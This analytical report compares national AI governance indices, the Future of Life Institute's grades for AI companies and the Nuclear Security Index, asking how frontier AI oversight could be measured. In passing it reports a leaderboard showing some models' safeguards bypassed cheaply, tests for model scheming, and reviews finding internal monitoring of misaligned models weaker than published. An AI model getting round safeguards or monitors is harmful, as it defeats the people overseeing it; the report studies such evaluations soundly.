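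The five indices disagree more about how the United States and China compare with other countries than about which of the two is ahead. The United States leads China in four of them. Four also put both countries in the top eight, while the Global Index on Responsible AI puts 26 countries above the United States and 41 above China. Its larger sample explains some of this difference, but even among the 40 countries in the Global Index for AI Safety, the responsible AI scores would put the United States 19th and China 26th. The other four indices all give points for at least one measure of size, such as computing power, research papers, patents or large models, and the Global Index on Responsible AI gives no points for any of these.

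### The gap in the responsible AI index

The two countries' final scores on responsible AI are 9.8 points apart. Before the penalty for government misuse of AI, the gap is 8.9 points, and the pillar scores published by Adeleke and colleagues show where it comes from:

| Pillar | Weight | United States | China | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 60% | 51.08 | 50.90 | 0.1 |
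| Civil society engagement | 10% | 48.05 | 33.27 | 1.5 |
| Enabling conditions | 30% | 72.99 | 48.51 | 7.3 |
| Score before the penalty | | 57.35 | 48.42 | 8.9 |

The penalty adds the remaining 0.8 points. The scores imply that researchers documented two categories of misuse by the American government and four by the Chinese one.

AI policy has the largest weight in the index but accounts for only about 1% of the gap between the United States and China. More than four-fifths of the gap comes from the enabling conditions, such as the rule of law, egalitarian democracy, labour rights and access to public information. The two countries' AI policy scores are about equal, and close to Nigeria's (51.18), so China's position 15 places behind the United States does not mean that the index rates its AI policies as worse. If China had American enabling conditions and nothing else changed, it would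 rank about 33rd.

There is still a good argument for including these conditions. A legal duty on AI companies has little effect if courts don't enforce it or officials can quietly waive it, and people wronged by an algorithmic decision need somewhere to complain. Their effect on catastrophic risk is less clear. A free press and independent courts protect whistleblowers and make it harder for a government to hide an accident, but a developer can use those courts to delay an order to withdraw a dangerous model. A higher score for the rule of law is therefore not evidence of better oversight of frontier AI.

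Countries with equal scores for AI policy can still have different policies, because the pillar covers 17 subjects, from gender equality to public procurement. China is ahead on the Trust and Safety dimension (64.16 to 59.21) and on Ethics and Sustainability (53.43 to 45.78). The United States leads on the other three dimensions. Its largest lead is on government use of AI in public services (62.11 to 31.29), which accounts for 6.2 points of its 8.9-point overall lead.

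The readiness index shows a similar pattern, although it measures a different concept with different indicators. The United States leads by 12.1 points, 6.6 of which come from Public Sector Adoption. The two countries tie on Policy Capacity at 92.50, China leads on Governance by 91.14 to 82.50, and the United States leads on Resilience by less than a point. If the index counted only those three pillars and kept their relative weights, China would lead by 87.6 to 84.2.

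So neither index gives much support to the idea that the United States leads because of its AI policy. Sam Daws, an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that EU, American and Chinese legislation is highly similar on system testing, safe deployment and performance monitoring (quoted in World Internet Conference, 2026). He was talking about AI in the real economy, though, and the rules for frontier developers differ more.

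### Missing data on China

Iida and colleagues write that China's rank probably understates its capabilities because the government is not very open about its initiatives, outsiders have little access to data on how China deploys AI, and Chinese technology companies operate largely apart from Western platforms and standards. They think the gap with the United States is "almost certainly narrower than the rankings suggest".

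They don't say which scores are too low, but Public Sector Adoption is the most likely candidate. China scores 49.02 on that pillar, well below Mongolia (69.40), Russia (69.78) and Kazakhstan (73.59). The Chinese state may use AI less than all three, but it seems more likely that researchers could not find the evidence, since outsiders can hardly observe how it uses AI. If China matched Kazakhstan on this pillar, its total would rise to about 80 and it would move up five places to third.

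China's rise from 23rd to eighth is hard to interpret for the same reason. Iida and colleagues attribute it to growing evidence of what China can do, including research output in 2024 that matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU combined. But the index's question and indicators also changed between the two editions, so the jump doesn't show how much the Chinese government improved in a year.

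Secrecy can also raise a country's score when an index deducts points for reported harm. The United States accounted for 27% of the AI incidents that Zeng and colleagues counted for 2024, and part of that share must reflect how freely its newspapers write about AI. A government may keep both a serious testing programme and a serious near miss secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether the resulting errors in its score cancel out.

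### What the publishers value

Chinese teams produced three of the five indices: AGILE, the Global Index for AI Safety and Fudan University's Global AI Governance Index. China comes first in only one of these, and in the safety index it ranks behind the United States and the United Kingdom, so the teams presumably did not simply favour their own country.

The AGILE result is also less dramatic than it sounds, because a small change in scores was enough to swap the two countries. Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024) reports that the first edition put the United States first with slightly above 70 and China second with 68.5. The United States later lost points for repealing the 2023 executive order. The repeal did remove some oversight, so the deduction is reasonable regardless of who publishes the index.

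A publisher's viewpoint has more influence on the choice of indicators. Under governance effectiveness, Zeng and colleagues report that China has 50.3% of the influential open models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared with 24.8% for the United States, and that public trust in AI is higher in China. Both are odd signs of effective governance, because nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous, and a trusting public may ask for less oversight than it needs.

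The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance made a similar choice in the Fudan index. One of the index's four equally weighted dimensions is inclusiveness, which covers the supply of open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), how well models work in many languages, and help with digital infrastructure in the Global South. China ranks first on inclusiveness with 75.1. Without this dimension, China would average about 70.2 and the United States at least 78.3, because the US inclusiveness score can't be higher than China's. The United States would then lead by at least 8.1 points instead of 6.1. Inclusiveness therefore narrows the gap by two points or more, though not enough to put China first overall.

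Officials can also benefit from a second-place ranking. The center presents the result as reflecting "the Chinese approach to AI governance", which favors balanced development over a contest for capability. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) repeats that interpretation and mentions that the central government and the Shanghai municipal government back the center's work. The scores don't support such a broad claim, because a country can score evenly on four dimensions without its policies having caused any of the results.

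Values also shape the indices published elsewhere. Adeleke and colleagues start from human rights and include a measure of egalitarian democracy among their enabling conditions, on which a one-party state is bound to do badly. Iida and colleagues call their framework normative. Many readers will think democracy belongs in any definition of responsible AI, and a Chinese official might think help for poorer countries does too. Both are acceptable views, but they have little to do with whether a state could stop a dangerous model.

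### Whether US state laws count

Index builders also have to decide which governments' laws to count. Adeleke and colleagues accept only national or federal frameworks, which excludes most American lawmaking on AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, the number of AI-related laws passed by US states rose from one in 2016 to 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, while Congress passed few. The next edition (2026) describes federal policy as moving towards deregulation even as state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. An index that counts only federal policy therefore captures this loosening but misses the stricter rules coming from the states.

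The federal rule also fits awkwardly with how the Global Index on Responsible AI treats Europe. Sixteen of the 26 countries ranked above the United States are EU members, and the index credits each of them with EU laws on up to ten indicators. This difference in treatment has some basis, since EU regulations bind companies throughout each member state and a Californian law does not bind companies throughout the United States. But for frontier AI, where the developers are located matters more than how much of the country a law covers, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies where several of the leading developers are based.

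Counting California's SB 53 would not change the American rank much. Full marks for a framework on "Safety and Security" are worth about two points of the final score, so gaining all of them would raise the United States only from 27th to 25th. Counting the law matters more in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which accepts state and provincial laws. A duty to report incidents, such as the one in SB 53, is enough for Tier B on its incident-reporting indicator, so this one state law could lift the whole country to that tier.

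Stanford's count of national laws is similarly unfair to China because it omits rules issued by ministries. A better measure of frontier oversight would credit any binding duty on a frontier developer, whichever authority imposed it, and separately record how easily that duty could be overturned. Congress could override California's SB 53, for example, and the state can't act for the United States in an international emergency.

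### Which state has better control of catastrophic risk

None of the five ranks answers this question. The Global Index for AI Safety comes closest, but it puts the two countries only 3.3 points apart. If its six pillars count equally, a 20-point difference on one of them could produce that gap. On the international participation pillar, the United States has ten ticks out of ten and China has seven. China's missing ticks are for a ministerial statement in Seoul, a 2024 document on military AI, and the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China therefore lost credit for its absence from a group led by its main rival, the United States. The index also dates from February 2025, before SB 53 and the latest two versions of China's safety framework.

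The World Internet Conference assessed both countries more recently, but it gives no total scores and warns readers not to treat its sample as a ranking. Comparing the two countries therefore requires looking at their rules.

The best argument for the United States is SB 53, a binding law written specifically for frontier developers. The federal government also set up a safety institute in November 2023. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) credits the United States with a risk management framework and joint testing of frontier models with other countries. Much of this is public, so outsiders can check it. But SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't require a regulator's approval before release, and federal policy is moving away from binding rules.

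The best case for China is that its national rules apply to services across the country. Zeng, Wang and colleagues point out that China is building systems for safety assessment and content labelling through its 2023 measures on generative AI and its 2025 measures on labelling. According to the World Internet Conference, version 3.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, has a part on managing the risks of agents. China also has an established emergency-response system, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) examines how companies' plans for dangerous capabilities could fit into it. The same paper cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations share methods with those in the United States and Britain.

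The Chinese rules also have gaps. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* discusses extending the generative AI rules to require tests for dangerous capabilities, which implies that they did not require such tests in 2025. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that a senior Chinese legal scholar wants the central government to have authority to pause AI systems that pose existential risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts how much concern about catastrophic risk explains the state's support for China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. It thinks the state probably mainly wants to take part in global discussions, while the leadership's immediate priority is economic growth through AI.

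On paper, the American duties are more specific to frontier AI, but the Chinese government can probably intervene against a company more quickly, with or without a special law. Whether the American or the Chinese approach gives better control depends on how good each country's tests are and whether officials would act on a bad result, and none of the five rankings measures either.

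## The Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies

Companies run most of the tests of frontier AI and usually decide when to release a model, so much of the evidence about catastrophic risk concerns them. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is probably the broadest comparison of their safety practices. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral. Most had highly ranked models on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and the institute also includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

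### How the panel grades a company

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (six), Current Harms (nine), Safety Frameworks (four), Existential Safety (four), Governance and Accountability (four), and Information Sharing (ten). They use companies' own documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They stopped collecting evidence for this edition on 3 June 2026. They also send each company 35 questions about things it may not have published, such as how it protects whistleblowers and who has tested its models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

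Seven outside experts then grade the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who led the AGILE Index and the Global Index for AI Safety. Reviewers give each company one letter grade in each domain that matches their expertise, and decide for themselves how to weigh the indicators. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 0 for an F, with about 0.3 more or less for a plus or minus), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains to get the overall score.

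Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score. A company that rose from F to A on Existential Safety would gain 0.67 points overall, the same as for an equal rise on Information Sharing.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade in Winter 2025 | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
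| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

Existential Safety is every company's lowest grade, or tied for its lowest. If the overall grade were a company's lowest domain grade instead of the average of its domain grades, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three leaders. These three scored above the rest because of their published research and their support for outside researchers.

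Grades have changed little at the top. The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies and gave Anthropic the best grade, a C, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The Winter 2025 edition graded eight companies, according to the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). All eight got Ds and Fs for existential safety, Tech Brew reported in *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025). Small changes between editions are hard to interpret because the institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents in 2026. xAI's fall from fourth to seventh reflects more than the new indicators. Reviewers cited reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children, and the company failed to answer the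 survey for the first time since the first edition.

### How far the reviewers differed

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed, but their written comments show some differences. Two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks, and another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and autonomous research. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at those companies.

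Some of these results could depend on one reviewer. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, one of them raising a company's grade by a full letter would add about 0.024 to its overall score, and more if fewer people graded that domain. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, so its fall from C+ to C could depend on one reviewer's opinion of one domain. The text of the 2026 edition gives OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place. Z.ai and Alibaba, 0.01 apart, are effectively tied. OpenAI would need about 16 of these one-letter changes to catch Anthropic, so first place looks fairly secure with this panel.

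### Criticisms of the index

The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group that promotes a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" alongside the index. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, these two would make up only about 3% of the overall score. The institute has more influence through its choice of reviewers. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, initiated the *Statement on AI Risk*. A panel with more sceptics might well have given higher grades for Existential Safety. But the institute leaves all the grading to the panel and publishes the evidence it gave them, so anyone who distrusts the reviewers can regrade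 the companies.

The reliance on published documents is a more serious weakness. The institute's staff can't verify what companies tell them and have to assume that official reports are true. They also can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Anthropic's biosecurity entry describes how nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are "Not Mentioned", and all three have an F for Risk Assessment. A company that ran the same tests as Anthropic but didn't publish them would presumably get an F too.

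One argument for crediting openness is that nobody should trust a test they cannot see, and a company with reassuring results has good reason to publish them. Dropping the Information Sharing domain would leave the companies in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba might swap places, but this is only a partial check because disclosure also affects the other domains. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Their answers may have given the reviewers more to credit, or careful companies may be more willing to answer.

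Benchmark results that one reviewer found "stronger than expected" helped Alibaba get a C− for Current Harms, the domain that depends most on how models perform. Alibaba got an F for Risk Assessment, and the contrast suggests that a company's models can behave reasonably well while the company discloses almost nothing about its tests for dangerous capabilities.

The grades may also be too harsh or too vague. Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so a company can't get an A just for being the best of a bad group, as it could under min-max scaling. But the six Fs for Existential Safety don't distinguish Meta, which has begun to engage with loss of control, from Mistral, whose leaders play the subject down. Harsh grading seems defensible for control of systems that could match or exceed human abilities, because half a plan may offer no protection. The complaint about vagueness is harder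 to answer. The institute criticises companies for setting safety thresholds without numbers, yet its own reviewers have no fixed weights, and a C doesn't show which failing kept a company from a B.

### Whether other ratings give the same order

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, so agreement with SaferAI's own rating of companies' safety frameworks would be weak confirmation of the grades. Tests of the models themselves are a better check.

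In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get past four models' safeguards and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each bypassed for under $300. These results fit the high rankings of Anthropic and OpenAI and the low ranking of xAI, but not Google DeepMind's grade, which is close to OpenAI's and three times xAI's in points. A company can evidently document its safety work well and still ship a model whose safeguards are cheap to bypass.

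Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index of model behaviour in December. It combines five evaluations and scores a model on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Including harmless requests prevents a model that refuses everything from ranking first. Companies get no credit for documents, so one of the main objections to the institute's grades doesn't apply to this index. But a refusal rate can't show whether a developer monitors its own agents or would halt a dangerous training run.

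### What Anthropic left out of its public report

Anthropic has the highest grade for Information Sharing, a B+, so its documents are a good test of how much outsiders can learn from what companies publish. In August 2026 it released a public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) with some passages removed. This version has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, which includes plenty that a reviewer could credit.

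Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, of the non-profit AI evaluator METR, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Neither the institute's panel nor any national index based on public sources could have corrected for this.

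The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. The review also came after the institute had finished collecting evidence, so it doesn't show that any particular grade was wrong. Other companies' private documents might look even worse, in which case Anthropic would keep its lead.

A later assessment shows how much can depend on the missing material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. The public version said AI was speeding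 up the company's research by less than a factor of two, while the private version said it was plausible that the speedup had exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. If she is right, grading the same documents more carefully would not help much. A government, unlike the institute, can pass a law that entitles its officials to read the internal versions of those documents.

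### From company criteria to national ones

Some of the institute's criteria can be turned into questions about a state, and others only make sense for a company:

| Domain | What a national index could ask | What applies only to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Must developers test for dangerous capabilities and admit outside testers? Does a public body run its own tests? | How skilfully a developer draws out its model's abilities |
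| Current Harms | Must AI-generated content carry a label? Does an agency investigate serious incidents? | A model's benchmark scores |
| Safety Frameworks | Must developers have a framework and follow it? Which official can order a stop? | The thresholds a company sets for itself |
| Existential Safety | Is there a government plan for loss of control, and public money for research? | A company's strategy for controlling its own systems |
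| Governance and Accountability | Does the law protect whistleblowers? | Corporate structure and mandate |
| Information Sharing | Must developers report serious incidents to the government? | Published system prompts, company pledges and lobbying |

The company index's measure of outside testing would also work well in a national index. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.7 in a simulated attack on a corporate network, and it and its American counterpart tested GPT-5.5. The company index credits the developers for allowing these tests, while a national index would credit the governments for running them. But Britain can't necessarily stop an American company from releasing a model that fails, so a national index needs separate indicators for a government's skill at testing and its power over developers.

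The timing of tests also matters. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". A national indicator of testing before public release would miss that period, when a model may already be working on the company's own systems.

The Future of Life Institute has already partly compared legal duties to assess risk across jurisdictions. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none did. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, and the Illinois law also requires independent audits. In China, the institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks or defines how to assess them. Shenzhen requires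 advance assessment of high-risk AI applications, but the rule doesn't cover the models from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere.

Whistleblower protection is the easiest item to transfer from the company grades to a national index. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, whereas a statute could cover employees at every developer in the country. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A national index should therefore record whether the law overrides such agreements and whether anyone has used it successfully, not just whether it exists. The World Internet Conference's scorecard already separates the duty to report incidents from a record of handling one.

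The Safety Frameworks domain applies less directly to governments. The reviewers examined who inside a company can halt a release, and found it unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind can do so independently of executives. Reviewers of a government would identify an official who can halt a release and check whether a minister responsible for promoting the industry can overrule that official. In the Existential Safety domain, public research funding is the clear counterpart to a company's funding of outside research. But a government's plan would have to differ from a company's, because officials would need to prepare for a developer's controls failing.

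Current Harms is the hardest domain to apply to countries, because a country has no refusal rate and averaging its companies' benchmark scores would only rate the companies again. Military use would mean something entirely different for a state, since the panel judges companies on what they supply, and a state would have to answer for what it buys and how it uses it.

### Credit for what companies do voluntarily

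Averaging company grades by home country is the quickest way to produce country grades. If Google DeepMind counts as British, as it does in the Global Index for AI Safety, the United Kingdom would lead with 2.01, based on that company alone, followed by the United States with 1.73, China with 0.74 and France with 0.33. France would come last even though Mistral operates under the EU AI Act, a contrast that the Future of Life Institute calls "European dissonance". Averaging also hides each country's weakest developer, the one that may matter most for a catastrophe. If each country took the score of its lowest-scoring company instead, the American lead over China would shrink from about one point to 0.18.

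Voluntary practices are also easy to abandon. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. An index that credited the United States for those pledges would have had to lower the country's score, even though no American official had acted. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

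There is still a case for counting voluntary work. A company's safeguards can stop an attack whether or not a law requires them, and a government may have obtained them through quiet pressure. A measure of how dangerous a country's AI industry is should therefore include company practice, but a measure of frontier oversight should include it only where the state could make a company continue a practice it wanted to drop. Whistleblower protection in California meets that condition because SB 53 applies regardless of company policy. Meta's bug bounties for catastrophic risks would meet it only if a law required them.

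Voluntary practices can be hard to distinguish from required ones. Many Chinese technical standards are recommendations, but regulators use them to judge whether companies have met binding rules. Penalties for breaking those rules include suspension of a service and fines of up to 5% of turnover. The institute thinks the grades of the three Chinese companies largely reflect this regulatory environment. A country index that added those grades to a score for Chinese law would count some of the same rules twice.

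Company grades can also miss what a government does. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. None of the 37 indicators measures a government's power to suspend a model. A country index should record the order as a rare case of a state acting against a specific frontier model. It should also record the order's legal basis, because a power over exports may not cover a model that a company uses only within the country.

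## The Nuclear Security Index as a precedent

Nuclear security is hard to measure for some of the same reasons as frontier AI oversight. The worst outcome, terrorists detonating a nuclear bomb, has never happened, a few countries hold most of the dangerous material, and governments keep much of their protective work secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, has nevertheless published an index of nuclear security since January 2012.

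In 2011, NTI recognised that little accessible data existed on how well countries protected nuclear material, and it wanted governments to be able to compare themselves with others facing similar risks. According to the index's first report, the Economist Intelligence Unit built the model and gathered the data. Economist Enterprise is the research partner for the seventh edition, published on 15 September 2026.

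The index covers the sabotage of nuclear facilities and the theft of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the materials that can fuel a bomb. It does not directly address proliferation, smuggling, disarmament or reactor safety. Its scope is much narrower than that of "AI governance", which makes its scores easier to interpret.

### What the 2026 edition found

The United States fell ten points to 66 out of 100, the largest fall for any country between two editions. It now ranks 14th of the 22 countries that hold weapons-usable material. Russia fell seven points to 47 and tied with Pakistan for 18th. Australia came first with 92 and North Korea last with 25.

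NTI (2026) attributes the American decline mainly to the erosion of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence, and the Russian one to suspended international cooperation and new production of weapons-usable material. The two countries hold 79% of the world's stock of this material. NTI's *What the data shows* adds that three American executive orders in 2025 weakened the regulator, and that Russia has produced enough new material since the 2023 edition for more than 300 weapons. It also names 12 countries, including Finland, Ghana, Jordan and the United Kingdom, as now driving progress.

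Many countries lack basic nuclear security protections. Of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 26 require staff to report suspicious activity, and only 12 require both realistic threat-based evaluations and regular mock attacks.

### Three rankings with different weights

NTI ranks countries with at least one kilogram of weapons-usable material separately from countries with less or none. Countries in the second group still matter because thieves could hide material there or move it through them. A third ranking covers the 48 countries and areas with facilities where sabotage could release dangerous radiation, whether or not they hold weapons-usable material. Iceland and the United States, which Oxford Insights scored within two points of each other on resilience to AI, never appear in the same theft ranking.

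NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023) gives the weights for the previous edition:

| Category | What it measures | Securing material against theft | Supporting global efforts | Protecting facilities against sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and Sites | Stocks of material, number of sites, transport, trends | 19% | Not included | 5% (sites only) |
| Security and Control Measures | Guards, accounting for material, staff vetting, cybersecurity, emergency response | 27% | Not included | 30% |
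| Global Norms | Treaties, voluntary commitments, published assurances | 19% | 45% | 23% |
| Domestic Commitments and Capacity | National legislation, an independent regulator | 19% | 30% | 23% |
| Risk Environment | Political stability, governance, corruption, armed groups | 16% | 25% | 19% |

Each score is a weighted sum, so here too a country can offset low scores on some indicators with high scores on others. But the indicators that matter most for control have more influence than their counterparts in AI indices. A single yes-or-no question, whether a country has an independent regulator, makes up 41% of a category worth 19% of the total, or about 7.8 points. If the 2026 weights are similar, that one answer could explain most of the American fall. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, by contrast, moving from the worst to the best score on the whole safety indicator adds three points.

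The ranking for countries without weapons-usable nuclear material is much weaker. Nearly half the score comes from the Global Norms category, which gives countries credit for steps such as signing treaties and joining international initiatives. These steps show support, but a country can take many of them without doing much at home. The Global Index for AI Safety has the same problem.

### How the index treats danger

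In the theft ranking of NTI's Nuclear Security Index, a country loses points for having more bomb material, having more sites, moving material often or building up its stock. In the first edition, the United States came 13th but would have come second without its large number of nuclear sites, according to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012). Most AI rankings, by contrast, count computing power and advanced models as assets.

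The size of the stockpile counts for about 7.2 points, slightly less than the independence of the regulator. This weight is defensible even for countries with hundreds of tonnes of material, because a thief could get enough for a bomb from one badly guarded building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts the approximate amount needed at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

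Adding danger and protection together makes the total hard to interpret. Under the 2023 weights, the United States' score of 66 could mean an average of about 81 on the other four categories if the country scored zero on Quantities and Sites, or about 58 if it scored full marks. Readers can change the weights in NTI's spreadsheet to see the score without that category.

The spreadsheet also offers weights from principal components analysis, a statistical method that favours the indicators that explain most of the variation between countries. Using these weights would cut the weight of Quantities and Sites from 19% to 3%. NTI warns against using them in place of its own because they don't reflect how much an indicator matters for security. The same would apply to exposure in an AI index, because how much it should count is a judgement about risk that can't be derived from patterns in the scores.

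### Expert advice and government review

An international panel advises on the indicators and weights. Its 14 members for 2026 come from countries including Argentina, Canada, India, Nigeria and South Korea, and serve in a personal capacity. The panel doesn't grade countries, unlike the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who do grade companies. This matters because a few members work for governments or the nuclear industry and might be reluctant to mark their own countries down. Researchers do the scoring, using yes-or-no questions where possible, which make a second team more likely to reach the same result.

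NTI also shows governments their provisional scores before publication. For the 2023 edition, it gave 49 countries and areas three and a half months to accept each answer or propose a different one with reasons. Twenty-six replied. The United Kingdom was the only nuclear-armed state among them, so the review brought no feedback from the other nuclear-armed states, whose answers mattered most.

Ten of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material replied. Judging by the changes NTI reports, those ten also had the highest scores that year, and they hold the top ten places in 2026. Replying may have earned them points by filling gaps in the public record, or well-run regulators may be more willing to talk to outsiders. The same question applies to the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies.

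Governments can use their replies to correct errors or to defend a weak record, and some have contradicted their own earlier answers. When a government contradicts itself, the researchers ask again and then look for other evidence. This seems safer than accepting whatever officials submit, as the OECD's policy database largely does.

NTI also handles changes in method well. It revises the indicators for each edition, then rescores earlier editions under the new rules, using the information that would have been available at the time. Without this, nobody could tell whether the American score fell because of what the government did or because NTI had changed the indicators, which is the problem with China's rise in the AI readiness index.

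### What researchers cannot see

The researchers read public laws, regulations and licence conditions, but never inspect a nuclear site. They assume that a country with good rules is more likely to have sound security at each facility. Wall thickness, locks and surveillance systems are secret, as are some of the regulations, and Israel and North Korea publish no regulations at all.

If a secretive government doesn't answer questions, the researchers use a proxy or give it a zero. Where soldiers guard the material, for example, the proxy is how sophisticated the country's military operations are, though a capable army could still guard a storeroom badly. NTI defends low scores for secrecy by arguing that missing information reduces international confidence. This is a fair reason to mark down a country's assurances to others, but secrecy isn't evidence that the material is poorly protected.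 Israel's score of 51 therefore reflects both weak rules and unknown ones.

Good rules can also fail in practice. At the launch of the 2014 edition, NTI mentioned a news report that guards at an important British nuclear weapons site had missed patrols because they were asleep. Such a lapse would not change an index of regulations. Also in 2014, a saboteur shut down a reactor at Belgium's Doel power plant and caused about €30 million in damage. After seven years, investigators concluded that an insider was responsible but could not find enough evidence to charge anyone (NTI, 2026).

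NTI has compared the scores with other measures, but these comparisons do not test security either. In 2023 the theft ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the World Bank's measure of regulatory quality, 0.87 with a peace index and 0.76 with GDP per head. Some of the correlation arises because the index's Risk Environment category already rewards stable, well-governed countries. The results are equally consistent with competent states protecting nuclear material better and with the index mostly measuring general competence.

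### Influence and objections

Governments pay attention to the index. A British government department co-hosted the 2026 launch at the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna, and NTI's *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026) lists officials from Senegal and Jordan among the speakers. All three countries are among those NTI praises. In the United Arab Emirates, The National reported the country's good result in *UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection* (2026).

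It is harder to show that the index has changed a law. After the 2023 edition, the Emirates tightened staff vetting and began requiring cybersecurity assessments and annual tests of emergency plans, all of which earn points in the index. But the country had opened its first nuclear plant a few years earlier, and the plant has since come under military attack, so it had better reasons to act than a ranking. In 2014 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that NTI had named Pakistan the most improved nuclear-armed state because it had updated its regulations, but this doesn't show why Pakistan updated them.

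The largest improvement coincided with the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings of heads of state between 2010 and 2016. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in the first edition to 22 in 2018. NTI's *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023) credits the summits with securing commitments from scores of countries to eliminate material or protect it better. Seven of those ten countries gave up all or most of their material within two years of the first edition, and some of that work had probably begun before the index existed.

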